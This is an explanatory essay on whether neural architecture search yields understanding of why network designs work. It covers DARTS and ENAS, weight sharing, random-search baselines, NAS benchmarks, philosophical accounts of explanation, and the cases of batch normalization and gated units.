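# Whether neural architecture search and AutoML yield understanding of why designs work

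## How automated search designs a neural network

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure. A program generates candidate structures, scores each one and keeps the best. NAS is a branch of AutoML, which automates design choices across machine learning, from cleaning the data to setting the pace of training. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only in the second half of the 2010s.

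A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", by passing numbers through a series of operations. Many of these operations contain weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The most common operation in image networks is the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image and computes one number at each position. Pooling shrinks the image by replacing each small patch with its maximum or average. The network's architecture is its choice of operations, their widths, and the connections between them.

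A hyperparameter is any setting that someone must fix before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. An architecture is therefore a set of hyperparameters, but unlike the learning rate, some of them depend on others. For example, whether layer five takes input from layer three is a choice only in a network with at least five layers.

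People designed neural networks by hand for years, and much of the progress in image recognition after 2012 came from new layouts they invented. The work took expertise and a great deal of trial and error, which Zoph and Le (2016) gave as their reason for automating it in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*.

### One candidate through the loop

A search has three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can consider, which people usually define. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate, and the evaluation gives that candidate a score. In symbols, the program looks for the architecture a in the space A that minimises L_val(w\*(a), a), where L is the loss, a measure of error, and w\*(a) is the set of weights that minimises the training loss L_train(w, a). Finding those weights is the inner problem, which is ordinary training. The outer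 problem is to compare the trained networks by their loss on validation data, which are examples held back from training.

Zoph and Le's search space consisted of stacks of convolutional layers. For each layer, the program chose a filter height and a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). Each layer had 64 possible settings, so there were about 10^27 possible networks of fifteen layers, not counting the different ways to connect the layers.

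Their search strategy was a small neural network, the controller, which outputs a design one number at a time. For example, it might choose 36 filters of height 3 and width 5 for the first layer, then continue layer by layer to the last. The program builds that network and trains it for 50 epochs, or passes, over 45,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes. The reward is the cube of the network's best accuracy on 5,000 other images during the last five epochs. The program then adjusts the controller's weights to make the choices in this design more likely if the reward beat the running average of earlier rewards, and less likely if it fell short. The controller then outputs the next design.

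The controller receives one reward for the whole design. If a candidate does well because of its wide upper layers and despite an odd filter in layer two, the update raises the probability of the odd filter along with the rest. These accidents should roughly cancel out over thousands of candidates, and the controller's proposals improve. But no single step isolates what a particular choice contributed.

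Zoph and Le ran 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) and trained 12,800 architectures in all. White and colleagues report that this took two weeks, while Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in an earlier survey also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, report three to four. The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images. A hand-designed network built on a similar scheme had an error rate of 3.74 per cent, but a more efficient variant of it had a lower rate, 3.46 per cent. Zoph and Le also made changes by hand at the end, fixing the position of two pooling layers, adding 40 filters to every layer of the best network and tuning its learning rate separately.

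Zoph and Le's search space also allowed skip connections, which pass a signal forward unchanged past one or more layers. Their networks concatenated these signals, whereas a residual link adds the signal to the output of an operation. One of the best networks they found had fifteen layers and an error of 5.50 per cent. When they removed all its skip connections, the error rose to 7.97 per cent, and when they connected every layer to every other, it was 5.56 per cent. The skip connections therefore improved that network's accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how.

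Other strategies use the same loop. An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, picks good ones as parents, makes a small random change to each, trains the offspring, and removes old or weak designs. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, a model that predicts a design's score without training the design, and uses it to pick candidates that look promising or informative. White and colleagues report that both strategies beat reinforcement learning in direct comparisons, and that reinforcement learning has since lost its prominence.

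### The size of a search space: the DARTS cell

Most later searches design a cell, a small block of operations that is repeated to build the network, rather than the whole network. People still set the macro-structure, meaning the number of cells, their width and how they are stacked. The best-known search space of this kind comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for "differentiable architecture search". The name now refers to both the search space and the algorithm.

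A DARTS cell takes the outputs of the two preceding cells as inputs and has four intermediate nodes, each holding a processed version of the image. In the finished cell, each intermediate node receives two edges from different earlier nodes. Each edge applies one of seven operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, and the identity, which is a skip connection. The node sums its incoming edges, so an identity edge and a convolution edge into the same node form a residual link. The cell's output is the concatenation of its four intermediate nodes.

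The possible cells can be counted one node at a time. The first intermediate node can take input only from the cell's two inputs. The second can also take input from the first node, and in general node k has k + 1 predecessors to choose from. There are k(k + 1)/2 ways to pick two of them. Each of the two edges can use any of seven operations, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, so node k has 49·k(k + 1)/2 options.

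| Intermediate node | Earlier nodes available | Pairs of earlier nodes | Options (pairs × 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 147 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 294 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 490 |

The choices at the four nodes are independent, so there are 49 × 147 × 294 × 490 = 1,037,664,180 possible cells, or about 10^9. A DARTS network uses two different cells. The normal cell keeps the image's height and width the same, and the reduction cell, which appears a third and two thirds of the way through the network, halves them. Any normal cell can go with any reduction cell, which gives about 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 architectures. This somewhat overcounts the different networks, because some cells are the same graph with its nodes in another order.

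A set of 10^18 networks can still be narrow. Each network is a stack of cells with two edges into each node, built from the same seven operations, which reflect what had already worked for human designers. White and colleagues explain that a small space with many hand-picked decisions makes good designs easy to find, while a large one built from primitive parts takes longer to search but can yield something new.

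### Scoring designs with shared weights

Nobody can train 10^18 networks, and training even a few thousand takes a lot of compute. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, pointed out that earlier searches trained each candidate to completion, measured its accuracy and threw the weights away. Their algorithm, ENAS, keeps the weights by building one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. Candidates with the same convolution in the same place share its weights.

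ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller generates designs and training adjusts the shared weights they use. In the second, the shared weights are fixed while the controller learns from the validation scores of the designs it generates. At the end, the program samples several designs, scores each on a single small batch of validation images and retrains only the best one from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours used by Zoph and Le. This technique, called weight sharing, takes little compute because adding an operation to the set of choices adds only that operation's weights to the supernet, while the number of designs in the supernet multiplies.

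DARTS replaces the controller with gradient descent, the method that also trains the network's weights. During the search, every edge applies all the candidate operations at once, including a "zero" operation that stands for no connection, and outputs a weighted average of their results. The mixing weight of operation o on an edge is exp(α_o) divided by the sum of exp(α) over all the operations on that edge. Because the α values are continuous, the program can improve them by gradient descent. It alternates between a step on α to lower the validation loss and a step on the network's weights to lower the training loss. When the search stops, each node keeps its two strongest incoming edges, each with its single strongest operation. The program then discards the search weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. Liu and colleagues reached a test error of 2.76 per cent on CIFAR-10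 after four GPU-days of search, compared with 2,000 GPU-days for an earlier cell search by reinforcement learning.

Weight sharing relies on the assumption that shared weights rank the candidates in roughly the order that separate training would. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiments reported in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the two rankings correlated but still differed widely, and the candidate ranked first with shared weights came only 15th to 19th when trained alone. White and colleagues cite studies on both sides and conclude that it is hard to predict whether the assumption will hold in a given case.

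Several groups found that DARTS is biased towards skip connections. One proposed cause is that the supernet is deep and hard to train, and skip connections help by keeping the training signal from fading. If so, a skip connection in a DARTS cell may be there because it helped to train the supernet, which is not evidence that it helps the finished network.

### Random baselines and lookup tables

Two random baselines recur in this literature and are easily confused. Random sampling draws one design from the search space and uses it, so its expected score is the average of the space. Random search, the simplest search strategy, draws many designs, scores each and keeps the best. One random draw has a 10 per cent chance of landing in the best tenth of the space. For the best of 24 draws, the number Liu and colleagues used for their baseline on images, the chance is 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92 per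 cent, provided the scores rank the 24 correctly. Random search is therefore a much harder baseline to beat, and *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found it competitive with leading methods of the time.

To compare search strategies fairly, researchers used to run each one many times, training the candidate networks in every run. With benchmark tables, a search can look up a design's score instead, because every design in a small space has been trained in advance and the results published. The first, NAS-Bench-101, covers 423,624 architectures on CIFAR-10, with three training runs each. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) uses a smaller cell with four nodes. An edge joins every pair of nodes, and each of the six edges takes one of five operations, so the space holds 5^6 = 15,625 cells. Dong and Yang trained all of them on three image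 datasets and released the accuracy after every epoch. Many of these cells amount to the same network, so White and colleagues count only 6,466 distinct architectures.

The DARTS space has far too many designs to train each one and record its score in a table. NAS-Bench-301 instead uses a surrogate model, fitted to about 60,000 trained DARTS architectures, to predict the score of any other. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports that such a model can track true performance better than a table does. It also reports that local search, which repeatedly tries the neighbours of the best design so far, had looked promising on small tables, but that this result did not carry over to realistic spaces. Conclusions drawn from 15,625 cell designs may therefore not hold for networks in general. Still, a complete table gives the scores of all theatypical and poor designs as well as the best one, which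 no ordinary search provides.

### From menus to code

By 2026 searches no longer had to start from a fixed menu of operations, because language models can write a network's code directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already run 1,773 experiments this way in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, by Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), a language model proposes and tests up to 160 architectures, then turns the best into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and up to eight interchangeable modules for each. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for the best combination. This system beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the language model a smaller role in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*. They judged that the models of early 2026 still struggled to write complex, valid architectures and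 fell back on familiar patterns, so their program extracts modules from existing code, recombines them by rule, and leaves only the remaining details to the model. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, published in November 2026, still uses shared weights, an older technique, for the first round of scoring, and fully trains only the design that survives a separate reranking.

Every search method produces a design and a score. For DARTS, the design is a diagram of two cells with edges numbering eight in each, and the score is an error rate of 2.76 per cent. The score is a reason to use the network, but it doesn't explain why the network works, and several explanations would fit it equally well. The wiring may suit images, it may suit only the small supernet used in the search, or nearly any cell from the same search space might have done about as well after 600 epochs of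 careful training. Choosing between these explanations requires further work and knowing beforehand what a satisfactory answer would look like.

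## What would count as understanding why a design works

Suppose a researcher studies the best cell from a search and concludes that it works because of its residual links. Four tests can check this claim. In the prediction test, the researcher uses the claim to rank designs that nobody has trained yet, then trains them to see whether the ranking was right. The transfer test repeats this on another task or with a larger network. In the intervention test, the researcher changes only the residual links and sees whether the score changes as the claim implies. The mechanism test is usually the hardest, because the researcher has to explain what happens inside the network, or during its training, to make that change affect the score.

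A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, the NAS-Bench-301 surrogate can predict an architecture's performance well without identifying a feature that someone could change.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a program generates image networks of 6 to 18 layers and puts a skip connection after every third layer. A researcher trains 500 of these networks and sees that accuracy rises with the number of skip connections. The researcher then proposes "add more skip connections" as a design rule, meaning a statement short enough for a person to apply. The rule correctly ranks the next 200 networks from the same program. Then the researcher edits a few networks by hand.

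| Network | Layers | Skip connections | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 6 | 2 | 90 |
| As generated | 12 | 4 | 93 |
| As generated | 18 | 6 | 95 |
| Two skip connections removed | 12 | 2 | 93 |
| Two skip connections added | 12 | 6 | 93 |
| Four skip connections removed | 18 | 2 | 95 |

The rule passed the prediction test but failed the intervention test because accuracy depended on the number of layers, and the program happened to add skip connections in proportion to the layers. Testing the rule on more networks from the same program would not have exposed the mistake, because it would still have ranked them correctly.

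### Causes and predictors

The skip connections in this example resemble a barometer. A fall in air pressure both lowers the barometer's reading and brings on a storm. The reading therefore predicts the storm, but moving the needle cannot start one. The philosopher Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses this case to distinguish explanation from prediction. In his account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

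Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance r the field is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone with this formula can work out that doubling the charge doubles the field and that doubling the distance halves it. The derivation adds up the contributions of small segments of the wire, and the same method works for a wire bent into a circle or for a charged sphere. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

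For Woodward, an intervention must be wholly responsible for the change in the supposed cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example of how this can go wrong. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they expect it to help, in which case giving them the drug changes the outcome through their expectation rather than through the drug itself.

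An extra branch in a cell adds weights, and the weights alone may raise accuracy. Error rose when Zoph and Le removed the skip connections from one of their networks, but this also removed inputs to later layers and the weights that processed them, so the missing connections may not be the only cause. The number of weights probably doesn't fully explain the increase either, since adding every possible connection didn't help. A cleaner experiment would have kept the number of weights fixed.

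Woodward also distinguishes invariance, which is whether a relation still holds when someone intervenes on the cause, from breadth of scope. A generalisation can correctly describe many different systems and still fail under intervention. So a rule that predicts well on ten datasets may be only a correlation, and a claim may be explanatory even if it holds only for small image networks. This is a reason to keep the transfer and intervention tests separate.

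The mechanism test requires more than Woodward does, since he already counts a claim that answers a range of what-if questions as an explanation. But knowing the mechanism helps in judging how widely a result will hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that small-scale models often fail to "scale up", because processes missing from the model become important at full size. Architecture searches often run on small networks and small images, and someone who knows why a cell works there can better judge whether it will work in a network a hundred times larger.

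### Understanding without calculation

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) tie understanding to what people can do with a theory. On this view, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Whether they can depends on the context, including their skills, and can change over time. An engineer who understood a cell in this sense could roughly predict how a network with twice as many cells would behave before training it.

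A good story can give people the same feeling of confidence. A reviewer of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that just-so stories seem able to meet de Regt's standard. The book requires explanations to be consistent and fit the evidence, but de Regt treats these requirements as values that scientists can rank and apply differently from case to case. The objection seems right for neural networks, where it is easy to think of a plausible reason for almost any design after seeing its score. An intervention can test such a reason because the result may contradict it.

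Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply de Regt and Dieks's criterion to discoveries made by computer. They imagine that chemists find the best material yet for storing energy, one that could revolutionise batteries. Krenn and colleagues would not count this discovery as understanding if chemists couldn't use the underlying principles in other contexts without computation. Much the same applies to the best cell from an architecture search.

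People can still get from a computer's discovery to a principle. In one example from Krenn and colleagues, a computer search for quantum-optics experiments found a design that produced considerably more entanglement (a quantum link between particles) than the researchers expected. The researchers worked out why, which gave them a new principle that physicists can apply without a computer. Krenn and colleagues call the computer in such cases a muse. They say it can also be a microscope, supplying data that experiments can't yet reach, or an agent that understands something itself, though they had found no example of such an agent by 2022. In architecture search, winning cells could act as a muse if people notice a pattern the cells share. A large sample of trained networks, like the ones behind the RegNet family of image networks, is closer to a microscope.

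Krenn and colleagues propose a test for whether a machine understands a scientific theory. The machine teaches the theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, Krenn and colleagues would credit the machine with understanding. An accurate list of scores wouldn't be enough to pass.

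De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, define technological understanding as the ability to achieve an aim by using an artefact. This is close to the view that a network is a made object, which engineers understand well enough when they can make it do its job. De Jong and De Haro expect different things of people who operate, design or find new uses for an artefact, so a taxi driver needs to know less about a car than a mechanic does. But they also require the user to recognise the qualitative consequences of the artefact's operation without having to operate it. A person who runs a search gets a working design but may still have to train and test every variation to find out what it does. De Jong and De Haro developed their account for physical artefacts and think extending it to software would take more theoretical work,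 so this application is tentative.

### Races and controlled experiments

The way researchers test algorithms also affects what they can learn. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compared most experiments on heuristic algorithms to track meets. An investigator runs a new algorithm against the old ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins. Hooker called this competitive testing. It shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because researchers pack each algorithm with every clever device they can think of, so the competitors differ in many ways at once. Hooker noted that structural engineers also run controlled experiments on materials, and that it would be absurd for them to learn only by building whole bridges and seeing which was strongest for its cost.

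Hooker's alternative, scientific testing, starts with a hypothesis about some factor and varies that factor. One example comes from Hooker's own work on the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the variables in a set of formulas can be made true or false so that every formula is true. A common algorithm picks a variable, tries both values, simplifies the formulas and repeats. Its branching rule decides which variable to pick and which value to try first.

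Hooker and V. Vinay tested two hypotheses about why some branching rules work better than others. The first was that good rules make the remaining formulas as likely as possible to have a solution, but experiments refuted the predictions of models based on this idea. The second was that good rules simplify the remaining formulas as much as possible, and its predictions agreed with experiment. Hooker and Vinay ran the rules in plain programs, without the usual devices for speed, so that nothing else would obscure the rules' effect. Their best times were therefore slower than some already published, and Hooker remarked that the study made no contribution by the usual standards.

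The same work on satisfiability shows that what predicts difficulty in random problems may not predict it in practical ones. Random problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. Hooker attributed this to structures that strongly affect difficulty and occur in practice but hardly ever in random problems. A design rule can mislead in the same way if the search space leaves out designs for which it fails.

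The published error rate of a searched network, such as the one for DARTS, is a competitive result under Hooker's distinction. Hooker accepted such comparisons for development, where the aim is a better product, but wanted controlled experiments for research. *Time to stop and think* (2024) renews the complaint by separating engineering from scientific research in metaheuristic optimisation, the field that includes evolutionary search.

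In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made related criticisms of machine learning papers, including some of their own. They objected to papers that present speculation as explanation or propose several changes without a proper ablation, which removes or changes one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. In one case they cite, Melis and colleagues found that a series of improvements originally credited to new architectures came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

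Lipton and Steinhardt add that an ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Researchers can also learn from a system's errors or from how it handles unusual inputs, and an ablation may show that a part is useful without showing what the part does.

### Batch normalization

This problem is not unique to automated search, because people have also designed successful networks without knowing why they worked. Batch normalization, one of Lipton and Steinhardt's main examples of speculation, was designed by hand. During training, a network processes examples in batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the unit's values x across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then scales and shifts the result using two learned numbers, γ and β, to give γ(x − μ)/σ + β. Networks with batch normalization train faster and more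 reliably, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it by default.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 and attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, and those outputs keep changing as the earlier layers learn. They argued that batch normalization steadies these outputs and so makes learning easier. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, and that later authors nonetheless repeated the explanation as fact. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that such a vague idea is hard to falsify.

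Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps training by making layer inputs more stable. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 in three versions: without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise after each normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a changing distribution, so it produced the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than those of the network without batch normalization, but it trained much better, and almost as well as the network with ordinary batch normalization. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

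Santurkar and colleagues ran a nearly ideal intervention test. They kept batch normalization, removed the stable means and variances that supposedly explained its benefit, and found that most of the benefit remained. Since means and variances could have been the wrong thing to measure, they also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's gradient (the direction and size of its next training step) when the layers before it update. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift. In a simplified 25-layer network, the version without batch normalization had almost none throughout training but still performed far worse.

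Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss landscape smoother. The loss can be pictured as a surface over all possible values of the weights, with the gradient as the slope at one point. On a smoother surface, the gradient remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can use larger steps. Early in training, gradients changed nearly a hundred times less along the direction of a step when the network had batch normalization. Other normalization methods gave similar smoothness and performance, even though they made the layer inputs shift more than in a network without normalization.

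The evidence for smoothness is less direct than the evidence against the original account. Smooth landscapes and fast training appeared together, and a mathematical argument connects batch normalization to smoothness under stated conditions, but no counterpart to the noise experiment keeps batch normalization while removing the smoothness. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, attributing the benefit to separate optimisation of the length and direction of the weights. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents the smoothing effect as a proposition that matters in certain situations, such as when γ is smaller than the standard deviation of the batch.

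### Gated units

Batch normalization came with an explanation, but *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) reported a successful change without one. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, contains feed-forward blocks that multiply an input by a matrix of weights, apply a simple function, and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first two steps with a gated linear unit, or GLU, which multiplies the input by two different matrices, applies the function to one result, and multiplies the two results together number by number, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The variant that uses the function Swish, which multiplies its input by a value between 0 and 1, is called SwiGLU.

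The extra matrix would have made the gated networks larger, so Shazeer cut the hidden units in each of their blocks from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. He scored the models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts missing text.

| Function in the block | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
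| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

The gate lowered the error with each of the three functions, which differed very little without it. A gated version with no such function scored 1.648, also better than any ungated block. This is good evidence that gating helped these models. As for the reason, Shazeer wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

Engineers adopted gated units anyway. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely used variant in language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. Researchers were also still testing which of its properties are necessary. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares it with a closed-tail gate at the same parameter count to test whether the gate needs to keep growing for large positive inputs.

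A partial explanation came six years after Shazeer's paper. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed two-layer networks with a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how similarly two training examples affect the network's weights. The training error can be split into components, each associated with one of the matrix's eigenvalues. With learning rate η, a training step multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so components with small eigenvalues take longest to disappear. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and the number of steps needed in the worst case grows in proportion to it.

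Lyu and colleagues showed that a gate approximately multiplies the matrix entry for examples i and j by xᵢ·xⱼ/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For random high-dimensional inputs, this factor is near 1 when i = j and near 0 otherwise, so different examples interfere less with each other during training. For n examples, the matrix's condition number falls from order n/d to order n/d².

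The theory also implies that an ungated network learns faster at first and that the gated one later overtakes it. Lyu and colleagues saw this in two-layer networks, on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits. Gating also lowered the condition number in two larger models, an image transformer and GPT-2. At a given training loss, gated and ungated networks had about the same gap between training and test performance, which suggests that gating mainly speeds up training. This explanation includes a mechanism and a prediction that came true, but its proof covers two-layer networks with random inputs, which are much simpler than a language model.

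### Search and hand design as practised

Anyone who faults architecture search for producing designs without explanations should hold human designers to the same standard. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation failed an intervention test, and Shazeer gave no explanation. People adopted both components because they worked, and better explanations came from separate research years later. A fair comparison therefore considers search and hand design as people practise them, including any analysis that follows, rather than comparing search with an ideal designer who understands every choice.

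Hand design can still make that later analysis easier. Ioffe and Szegedy gave a reason for their design, which Santurkar and colleagues could then test, and Shazeer changed one component while holding the size of the network fixed. A conventional search varies many choices at once and produces no explanation for any of them. Researchers who want to explain the winning designs have to start from the search's record of designs and scores, though this can cover thousands of trained networks, far more than a person would normally produce by hand.

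## How much of the performance comes from the search

An architecture search combines a strategy for picking candidates with a search space and a recipe for training the final network, both of which people supply. To find out what the strategy adds, a researcher can replace it with random selection, keep the space and the recipe fixed, and compare the scores. This is an intervention test of whether the strategy causes the good score.

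Three groups published such comparisons in 2019. They tested methods from 2018 and 2019 on small datasets, so their results are now dated, but researchers still use the same kind of baseline.

### Three comparisons from 2019

Li and Talwalkar gave random search a better chance than earlier papers had. The ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper with the best of 24. Li and Talwalkar added early stopping to random search. Their program trained each random design for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this with the best quarter of those that remained, up to 300 epochs. It tried more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days.

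Li and Talwalkar then trained the winning architecture ten times with different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. The best run had a test error of 2.85 per cent, against the 2.89 per cent published for ENAS, and the average was 3.03 per cent. DARTS still had a lower error, with a published average of 2.76 per cent and 2.78 per cent when they reran it. Its lead over random search was about half what the DARTS paper had reported, because the random baseline in that paper averaged 3.29 per cent.

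Random search did better still with weight sharing. Li and Talwalkar trained a supernet on randomly drawn designs, used it to score thousands more, and kept the best. The resulting network had an average error of 2.85 per cent, but six repetitions gave averages from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent. A single run can therefore make a search method look better or worse than it usually is. Short training runs were also an unreliable way to compare designs. Of the cells from four DARTS searches, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600.

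Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced search methods at major conferences since 2018, and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six came with code for both the search and the final training, but none came with the random seeds.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search with random sampling, the weaker baseline. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which relies on a learned predictor of performance, ten times each with different seeds. They also drew ten random designs from the same space and trained every network the same way. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The second task is measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words,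 so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | p-value | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (per cent) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 0.73 | 96.79 | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 0.62 | 96.62 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 | 0.02 | 96.86 | 0.00 |
| Random sampling | 60.13 | – | 96.44 | – |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the method were no different from random sampling. On the Penn Treebank, only ENAS had a lower average than random sampling, and that difference could easily be chance. NAO was probably worse than random sampling. On CIFAR-10, all three methods did better than random sampling, by less than half a percentage point.

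Yu and colleagues wrote that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. Their p-values don't support this for the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, where two of the three searches, ENAS and NAO, made small gains that are unlikely to be due to chance.

The gains may be so small because nearly every design in the space is good, or because the searches miss much better designs. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues tested the searches on spaces where they knew the score of every design. One space contained 32 small recurrent networks (networks that read a text word by word), each of which they trained ten times. None of the three methods ever found the best of the 32, and DARTS never found any of the best five.

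The other search space was NAS-Bench-101, which contains 423,624 image networks. Their average accuracy is 90.93 per cent, and the best reaches 95.06. The best design that ENAS found in ten runs ranked 96,939th. If a design ranks r among N, the chance that at least one of ten random draws beats it is 1 − (1 − r/N)^10. That chance is 93 per cent for ENAS, 76 per cent for DARTS and 38 per cent for NAO.

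Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of designs by shared weights with the ranking by separate training. Tau is the share of pairs of designs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the recurrent networks, tau averaged −0.004. For the largest set of image networks it was 0.195, which means that the rankings agreed on about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Such scores therefore give a search strategy little information about which designs are better.

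MacLaughlin, Dhamala and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Efficient Neural Architecture Search for Sentence-Pair Tasks*, got mixed results with ENAS on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They tuned the hyperparameters of every method they compared, with 200 or more trials. ENAS cells scored 1.33 points higher than random cells on average in one model and 0.9 points lower in another.

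### Relative improvement

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each method comes with its own search space and training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, proposed to measure each method against random designs from its own space, trained with its own recipe. The relative improvement, in per cent, is

100 × (accuracy of method − accuracy of random sampling) / accuracy of random sampling.

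The averages for NAO on CIFAR-10 in the table above give 100 × (96.86 − 96.44)/96.44, or 0.44 per cent. Yang and colleagues obtained the same figure in their own runs.

The measure makes gains look small when accuracy is already close to 100 per cent. In the same example the error falls from 3.56 to 3.14 per cent, so the network from the search makes about 12 per cent fewer mistakes, which an engineer might well consider worth the search.

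Yang and colleagues tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches and trained eight random designs. The table shows the relative improvement for four of the methods. P-DARTS is a variant of DARTS that searches in stages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports events | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
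| P-DARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |

Across all eight methods, 27 of the 40 values are positive, but only seven exceed 1 per cent. P-DARTS was the only method to beat random sampling on all five datasets. Yang and colleagues suspect that the methods performed less consistently on datasets other than CIFAR-10 because their inventors had tuned the hyperparameters on CIFAR-10. If so, some of the performance credited to the search strategies came from tuning to that dataset.

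### The spread of scores in the DARTS space

Yang and colleagues then investigated why random designs do so well. They drew 214 designs at random from the DARTS space and trained each in full on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, with an average of 97.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23. No search strategy could have done much better than the average in this space.

The training recipe mattered more than the search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs under ten recipes, ranging from plain training to one with every popular trick, including blanking out a square of each training image, switching off random paths in the network during training, and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Accuracy differed by over 3 percentage points between the simplest recipe and the fullest, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With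 the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15 per cent, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

One of these tricks was to widen the network to 50 channels. That is an architectural change by the definition used here, so training does not account for all 3 points. But the width of a DARTS network is part of its macro-structure, so the search does not determine it.

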